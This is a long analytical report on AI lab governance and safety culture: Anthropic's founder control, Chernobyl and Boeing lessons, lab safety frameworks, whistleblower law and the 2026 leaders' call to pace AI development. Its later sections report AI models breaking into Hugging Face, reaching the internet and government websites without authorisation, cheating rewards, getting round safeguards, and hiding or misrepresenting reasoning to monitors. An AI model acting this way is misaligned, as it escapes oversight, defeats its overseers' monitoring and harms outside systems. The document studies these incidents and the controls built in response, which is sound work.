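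Founder control has not obviously harmed investors in other technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on companies that have gone public since 1980. In their first three years, the shares of technology companies with two or more classes of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand more control, so the figures don't show that control caused the better returns. But they suggest that investors will accept founder control, which makes it easier for a lab's founders to raise money without giving up votes.

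Anthropic's examples are weaker evidence of sacrifice. Image generators would have competed for chips with Claude, its main source of revenue, so an executive who cared only about profit might also have decided against building them. Anthropic also made these choices before it had public shareholders and before Class F existed. They show what the founders wanted to do, whereas Class F would matter only if new investors objected.

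Shareholders are also only one source of pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a business plan built on AI systems that improve AI, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A 50.1% vote cannot protect the founders from competitors, and if the founders believe they must keep up, investors don't need to force them to.

### The last check on the founders

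Critics can point out that the founders have influence at almost every level of the arrangement. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that they helped select the first trustees. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and, under Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, sits on its nominating and governance committee. The founders and shareholders elect three directors, and the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who otherwise finds the experiment interesting, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

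The trustees' expertise is also a problem. The four current trustees have experience in health charities, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could probably recognise a dishonest executive, but they might struggle to reject the judgement of seven founders, some of whom are leading AI researchers.

Dario Amodei has one of seven votes in the Founder LLC, so he lacks Zuckerberg's unilateral control, and four of the other founders could vote him off the board. But the seven left OpenAI together because they agreed about AI, and they have stayed together since. They are therefore more likely to notice one member behaving badly than a mistake all seven share. Several labs copied the same mistaken scaling rule after GPT-3, which shows how easily capable researchers can share an error.

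The founders need employees' consent to overrule the trust, so employees could be the more independent check. They know the models well, and some joined because of the company's commitment to safety. But many also own shares and chose to work for these founders. Backing the trust would mean siding with outsiders against the people who hired them, possibly when a delayed release was about to lower the value of their shares.

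Under Delaware law, public shareholders with a large enough stake can, without winning a vote, sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. Courts generally accept the directors' decision about that balance if they were informed and had no personal interest in it, so a suit is more likely to expose carelessness than to reverse a decision the directors had considered properly.

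On balance, the trust's power to choose four directors is a real check on the chief executive but a weak one on founders who are united and supported by their staff. The case for founder control depends on the founders remaining cautious and right, since their votes would also protect them if they became reckless. Meta's record on children's safety is a reason to be wary of relying on founders' caution and judgment.

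Anthropic could protect costly safety decisions from investors without giving the founders a way around the trust. It could require the trust's directors to approve the release of its most dangerous models, and bar founders and employees from overriding that requirement. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can halt a release. Anthropic's prospectus does not make it immediately clear who has the final say on releases, according to Stokel-Walker, and Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

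## Safety frameworks and safety culture: who decides and who can object

A board or trust can overrule a lab's leader about a danger only if it learns of the danger in time. That usually depends on much more junior staff, who see the test results and choose whether to report them. Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organisation's members treat danger in daily work. AI labs have written down many of their safety procedures since 2023, but the chief executive often still makes the final decision, and staff who object have only recently gained legal protection.

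### What links leaders to safety

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. That report mostly blamed the plant's operators, who broke rules during a test. In 1991 the group defined a safety culture as one in which nuclear safety gets the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority".

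In 1992 the group revised its account to give more weight to the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Engineers had noticed this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. The group concluded that safety culture had been poor throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including among the people who designed and regulated the reactors.

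The group based its ideas about leadership on experience, not measurement. Psychologists have since measured safety climate, which is how much priority employees think their managers give to safety. In 2006, Sharon Clarke published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies. Safety climate had a correlation of 0.50 with voluntary safety activities such as raising concerns, 0.43 with following safety rules, and only 0.22 with having fewer accidents. Climate therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in accidents (0.22 squared).

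Part of that link may run in the other direction, because people who have seen colleagues get hurt think less of their managers. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated the two directions and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. But employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of safety climate.

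An experiment Dov Zohar reported in 2002 gives better evidence that managers cause some of the difference. Supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety, and their own managers saw the same figures and told them that safety mattered. These supervisors began to discuss safety more often, minor injuries fell, and more workers wore earplugs. Supervisors in the comparison groups did not change how often they discussed safety.

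These studies mostly concern direct supervisors and common injuries, so they are weaker evidence about chief executives and rare disasters. The injury record at BP's Texas City refinery was improving before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had wrongly treated its injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. A frontier lab could make a similar mistake if it judged its safety by how rarely its chatbot gave offensive answers.

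### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. In a September 2020 investigative report, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, mistaken technical assumptions, Boeing's concealment of information, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration.

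Boeing had strong financial reasons to treat MCAS as a minor change. It wanted pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it. Boeing did not tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

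Some employees did object. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and recommended stopping production. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson's warning was about manufacturing, not MCAS, so heeding it might not have prevented the crashes, but it shows that a clear warning from an experienced manager was not enough to stop production.

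The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to check Boeing's designs on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019 and replaced him with David Calhoun. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress still found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Many employees did not understand how to report concerns. Boeing had reorganised the unit that checked designs for the FAA to make retaliation harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

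Replacing the leader therefore had not repaired the culture within four years. But Calhoun had been a director since 2009, so the case is a weak test of what an outsider with different beliefs could have done. It is better evidence that an inspector's independence depends on who sets the inspector's pay.

### Who decides under the labs' frameworks

AI labs also depend largely on their own employees to judge their products. The table compares three safety frameworks from 2025. OpenAI's column describes version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began rewriting in August 2026. Anthropic's column describes version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced. Google DeepMind's column describes the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

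| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a model | OpenAI's staff, and outsiders where OpenAI thinks it necessary | Anthropic's staff, with some outside testing | DeepMind's staff, with some outside testing |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the reports, with comments from reviewers | Staff who draw up a plan for handling the risk |
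| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils at DeepMind or Google |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board | Google's management |
| Who changes the text | The chief executive or designee, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | DeepMind and Google |

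At OpenAI, the chief executive or designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. Members serve for a year, and the same leadership decides whether to reappoint them. Leaders can also make decisions without the group, so it cannot delay them, or "filibuster", by withholding its advice. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

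There are good reasons to give one person the final decision. A committee that nobody can overrule might reject every model to avoid blame, and a single decision-maker knows they will be responsible if something goes wrong. But a chief executive who underestimates a danger can appoint like-minded advisers, accept the remaining risk and approve a looser rule for next time. OpenAI's board can reverse such a decision, but only if it hears about the disagreement.

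Anthropic divided these powers a little more. Its chief executive needed the agreement of the Responsible Scaling Officer and, before deploying a model, had to show the decision to the board and the trust. But in 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a fellow co-founder who had worked with the chief executive since before Anthropic existed. The rule on changing the policy's text was stronger, because the chief executive could propose a change but not approve it alone.

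OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its own safeguard requirements if another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, much as DuPont decided for itself what its pledge on CFCs meant.

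Laws have made changes to safety frameworks easier to see. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The legal department supervises changes to the framework, and OpenAI must present important ones to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee and publish its reasons within 30 days. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This makes the framework harder to ignore, although a fine of that size would barely affect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the company can still change the framework.

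The newer document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for decisions about releasing models. The law has therefore added publicity and a penalty but has not given anyone new the right to make those decisions.

### OpenAI's rules after the break-in

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

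OpenAI announced the rewrite of its safety framework on 18 August 2026, while it was investigating whether its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The rewrite was still unfinished when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that threshold. OpenAI had at least paused some of Astra's training in the meantime, so it did not treat the missing update as permission to continue as normal.

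The model that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped notice because OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring only models judged dangerous works badly if that judgement is wrong, so OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models above a certain capability.

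In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a safety case before the company continued any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a detailed, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The approach puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities lets them proceed unless a test finds one. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

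The fullest version of the new rules appeared on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three stages for a model: research, everyday use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers. A safety review of the model and its safeguards must precede each move to the next stage. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

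The review before internal use fills a gap in older rules that focused on release. Once employees use a model in their ordinary work, it can access the internet, OpenAI's source code and the company's internal messages. A dangerous model could do considerable harm with that access even if it were never released to customers.

Some of the new rules take decisions away from managers. On 20 September, an agent in training used a weakness in the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job. The system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A new central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher did not build in an off switch.

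The automatic stop is the more important change for safety culture. In September the alarm worked quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards. A faster off switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to use it, and an employee may hesitate to interrupt an expensive training run.

OpenAI's safety reviews are more open to pressure. In the Japanese account, the Safety Advisory Group "may" check decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The group must also gather information from more sources than before. OpenAI told Constantin that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists may understand each danger better, but this arrangement makes it particularly important that Jain is willing to disagree with the chief executive.

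### The right to warn

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report and released former employees from it.

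The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, and that many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

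SB 53 met part of this demand in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report each month on their response.

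The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. An employee may also struggle to show that a danger is specific when the worry is that nobody knows what the model will do.

European law has different gaps. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It applies to a wider range of workers, and it protects some who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But workers must be reporting a suspected breach of the law, not just a danger. The directive may also be of little use to a researcher in San Francisco, where much of the work takes place.

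*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Any employee can now propose that the company disclose an incident publicly, according to 日本時事新聞. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints, decides and can reject the proposal.

Outside assessors working within a lab might make objections harder to suppress. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from within. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors still depend on OpenAI for access, as Boeing's inspectors depended on Boeing for their jobs, but they can return to their own organisations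 if OpenAI ends the arrangement.

### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

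The sources gave two technical reasons. The first was that more capable models become better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, including by getting round safeguards. The second was that researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but the most advanced models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

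Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first. This resembles the disconnect the expert panel found at Boeing, but the evidence is much weaker. Two dozen people are a small part of two large workforces, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean a majority or a few dozen. But only people who work with unreleased models can compare what executives say with what the models do.

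The companies' answers don't directly contradict the employees. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also objected to one proposed solution, reserving the strongest models for internal use, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

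Anthropic is right about this, and the point also applies to oversight. Outsiders can test a released model and customers can complain about it, but only employees and any assessors the company lets in can warn about a model it keeps internal.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies' safety practices. For its December 2025 index, eight independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks, governance and plans for controlling superhuman AI. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling superhuman AI.

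The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, so it is not neutral, although it left the grading to the reviewers. The grades are based mostly on what companies publish, which is a more serious problem. A lab can improve its grade by publishing a good whistleblowing policy that employees are afraid to use. The grades also predate the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI discovered that it had not been monitoring a model it should have monitored.

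The index is more useful for comparing specific practices than for predicting accidents. In its July 2025 edition, the institute found that OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements. To measure safety culture, someone would need to ask employees confidentially whether their managers welcome bad news, as safety climate researchers do, and publish the results for each lab.

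### Responsible employees and irresponsible companies

A company can act recklessly even if everyone who works there is decent and would prefer it to be careful. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment. Suppose releasing a model has a 1% chance of destroying the world, and holding it back has a 10% chance of bankrupting the company. Shareholders get nothing in either disaster. On financial grounds alone, the company should release the model, because it then has a 99% chance of surviving instead of 90%, even though almost any employee would choose bankruptcy over the end of the world.

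A lab can end up with few internal objections without deceiving or threatening anyone. People who are very worried about AI may refuse to join, and employees who share that worry may leave because they feel ignored. Other employees know only about their own part of the work. Someone who refuses a task expects a colleague to do it a week later, so refusing seems to sacrifice a career and achieve nothing. As a lab grows quickly, it hires many people who treat the work as an ordinary job. Managers can then sincerely report that few employees have complained.

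Many employees believe that their company's survival makes the world safer, because a less careful competitor would take its place. This could be true at one lab, but people at several competing labs believe it, and only one of those labs can be the most careful. If they are right, almost any commercial decision is also a safety decision, since the company needs money to stay ahead.

The argument explains how a careless company could arise, but it doesn't establish whether any particular lab is one. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are evidence against its simplest version, in which companies always put money first, but they aren't conclusive because further break-ins would also have cost the company money.

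The Brookings essay on researchers' power is more hopeful and argues that researchers have barely begun to use their influence. They could ask for an elected representative on the board, or for a works council, a body through which employees advise management in some countries. The essay acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop a release. Such bodies would help, because employees who act together don't have to wonder whether a colleague will quietly take over a task they refuse.

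Employees have won such disputes before. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and made the pledge on AI weapons that it later dropped. Employees can also use their power to support an executive rather than restrain him, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to restore their chief executive. An elected director or works council would give employees more lasting influence than a protest, though employees who own shares might elect someone who favours a quick release.

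Researchers may also have limited time to use this power. Mills lists AI research among the fields where the unreleased models have advanced rapidly, and a lab that can give the work to a model has less reason to fear losing its researchers.

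## AI company leaders endorse slower development, 2026

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four competing AI labs publicly agreed that the industry should improve its models more slowly. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, and did so again later in September. Supporters thought the leaders were finally acting on fears they had expressed for years, while critics suspected them of trying to write their own regulations.

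### Before the essay

In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic wrote that the world might benefit from slower development if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI systems' research on AI through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

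OpenAI was the first to stop any work, announcing on 18 August that it had halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the halt to the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Some of the work had restarted by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned training run was still on hold, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Altman said the pause would delay later models but not the next ones.

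Other tests had gone wrong that summer. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models in July. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test, and that some of their behaviour might have been deceptive.

By September, Altman was considering a slowdown that included his rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

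### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all".

His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents with similar flaws but greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that every frontier lab should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

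Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time could not carry out cyberattacks or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models could do both, so researchers could learn from them. He believed an extra year or two of alignment research before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

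He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

One proposed step would have each company give a team from an outside organisation such as METR the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the regulators who work inside some banks. Without them, competitors could not check a lab's claim to have slowed down. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

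He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This would require government support, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China's, where it was possible to verify compliance.

Without an agreement with China, American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. Amodei wrote that if they slowed by more, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security. If the American lead were nine months, companies could spend a total of nine months on additional safety work, and they could do so again for the next model only if they had rebuilt their lead.

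This limit makes it harder to get the extra year or two Amodei wanted. Anthropic wrote in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese labs were "not far behind" in model intelligence. Amodei proposes both talks with China and strict controls on exports to it. The controls might preserve or widen the lead, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate.

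### Endorsements and a second pause

The endorsements came within nine hours. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk's support was the most surprising because, although he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, he had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown.

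In a Fortune interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do that work better if it stayed private.

OpenAI's second pause followed eight days later, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's November account of its new rules, states that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had also disclosed that some of its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which made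 unauthorised behaviour a greater concern.

### Old fears and new evidence

The leaders' warnings may simply reflect long-held beliefs. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) traces Amodei's beliefs to October 2013, when he debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worried about superintelligence. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

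Amodei was already interested in coordination in 2017. In a podcast that year, while he was an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could learn to cooperate. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that they form a coalition of labs and eventually work with an international body. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei's early interest is better evidence of his beliefs than a general statement that AI is dangerous, because the 2017 proposal resembles the 2026 one and he had no company of his own to protect at the time.

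Alexander also points out that people without a stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

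But a fear that dates from 2013 cannot by itself explain a change of policy in 2026. Amodei had the same fear in 2023, when he saw no point in a pause, and he spent the next three years building more capable models.

New evidence explains OpenAI's timing well, since the company stopped training within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in and again when a model reached the internet. It explains Anthropic's timing less well, because Anthropic had suggested a conditional slowdown in June, before the break-in. Amodei also cited the faster progress he had seen since the summer, which may have mattered more to him. Outsiders can't easily check this because they lacked his access to unreleased models.

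People also drew different lessons from the same incidents. Donald Trump repeated that he would not slow AI down. Akshay Krishnaswamy, the chief architect at the software company Palantir, said people could work out how to scale models safely, partly by making them open. Nobody disputed that the break-in had happened, but people who already feared losing control of AI were more likely to see it as a preview of a catastrophe than as a fault engineers could fix.

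Staff may have influenced the leaders too. The employees' letter came two months before the endorsements, and Siddiqui lists resignations among the reasons for OpenAI's new caution. Leaders who need to keep researchers worried about AI have a reason to sound concerned, whatever they privately think.

### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when companies get the government to write or enforce rules in their favour, often at the expense of smaller competitors.

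In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei decide what to do about it. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to go public when he proposed a slowdown. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage", and a slowdown that preserves every company's position is most attractive to the one in the lead.

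Berkowitz suggests a more defensive motive, that slowing down voluntarily might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and members were begging the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. He had been threatening action in the Senate when OpenAI announced its August pause, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026).

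Alexander convincingly rebuts the claim that the companies invented the danger. The companies could not have planned in 2013 to influence a law in 2026, and academics and former employees would gain nothing from such a plan. He also thinks the plot would be "incredibly dumb". Telling the public that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid strict regulation, as Sanders's proposal shows.

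The reply is weaker against the defensive motive. A leader can sincerely fear AI and still choose to say so when a bill is approaching, in terms that suit the company, so the history of Amodei's views does not explain why he published that week.

Self-interest is also too flexible an explanation to be very informative. A critic can say that Anthropic supports a slowdown to protect its lead and that Musk supports one to gain time to catch up, but the same critic could have attributed their opposition to self-interest just as easily. A better test of their motives is what the companies have given up since endorsing a slowdown.

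### What the companies gave up

OpenAI made the clearest sacrifice by delaying a model and stopping expensive training runs, although Amodei wrote the essay. It did so while behind Anthropic in revenue, with $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue was up from $5.7 billion in the first quarter, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Yicai cited reports that investors were disappointed.

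Yicai reported that some internet users doubted OpenAI's explanation. They asked how outsiders could know that it had completed its safety work, and whether labs would start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. Because computing power was scarce, OpenAI also lost somewhat less by pausing if it could use the idle chips to serve customers. Another uncontrolled model could also have harmed it far more than losing two weeks of training. These points make the sacrifice smaller, but OpenAI still made one, because it kept its largest run on hold after the two weeks had ended.

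The delayed share offering is weaker evidence. Altman gave safety as the reason, but large losses and slow growth would also have made an offering in 2026 difficult. Reports in July had already suggested that OpenAI might go public in 2027, so he may have given up very little.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised it would do unilaterally. This exposed the company to embarrassing reports but did not require it to delay a model. Its most expensive stand was its refusal to allow the US government all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district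 court largely sided with Anthropic in August but that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic was therefore willing to lose customers for a principle, although that principle concerned how people use AI and not how fast companies develop it.

The October prospectus shows most clearly what Anthropic will not do. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the company will accept evaluators but will not slow down on its own, because it thinks the rest of the plan is useless unless the whole industry joins. That is consistent with Amodei's essay, which committed unconditionally only to the evaluators. But Sacks had asked the companies to go first, and Anthropic declined.

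The prospectus is harder to reconcile with what Amodei wrote about recursive self-improvement. He named it as his first concern, and in November he proposed a legal speed limit to prevent companies from fully automating the process. Yet Anthropic's business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, depends on achieving recursive self-improvement. Amodei could sincerely want a limit on every company and still have Anthropic move fast until there is one. If so, his belief affects the laws he asks for more than the research his company does.

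In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. These warnings are poor evidence of what its leaders believe, because a company that discloses a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic wanted to look like a normal company, and so played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

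Musk's and Hassabis's posts did not commit their companies to anything specific, so the two men gave up almost nothing by posting them, though both may have been slightly embarrassed to agree with a rival.

### Whether competition leaves leaders a choice

If competition determines how fast labs work, the leaders' agreement matters little. A frontier lab needs huge amounts of money for computing, and investors provide it because they expect a return. If one lab slows down alone, its customers move to a better model, its revenue falls, and the next round of investment goes to a competitor. The cautious lab falls behind the frontier, and another lab builds the dangerous model anyway. On this argument, any lab that stays at the frontier must behave much like the others, whatever its leader believes.

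*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Labs also have to stop customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its success depended largely on having the best models, and that their abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

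OpenAI's pauses show that the argument is too strong when applied to pauses of weeks or months. The company stopped some of its training twice and delayed a model while losing money and trailing its main competitor, yet it remained at the frontier. Anthropic had even more room to pause. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before its public offering. Its founders' special share also prevents outside shareholders from outvoting them.

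A longer delay would be harder because Anthropic has committed to buying computing that costs several times the cash it has, and some of its contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. It warned that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements and endanger its access to computers. The founders' votes would not prevent that. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the people who can pause a release would still have that authority after the company missed a revenue target. No lab has yet had to demonstrate that authority by holding back its main product for a year.

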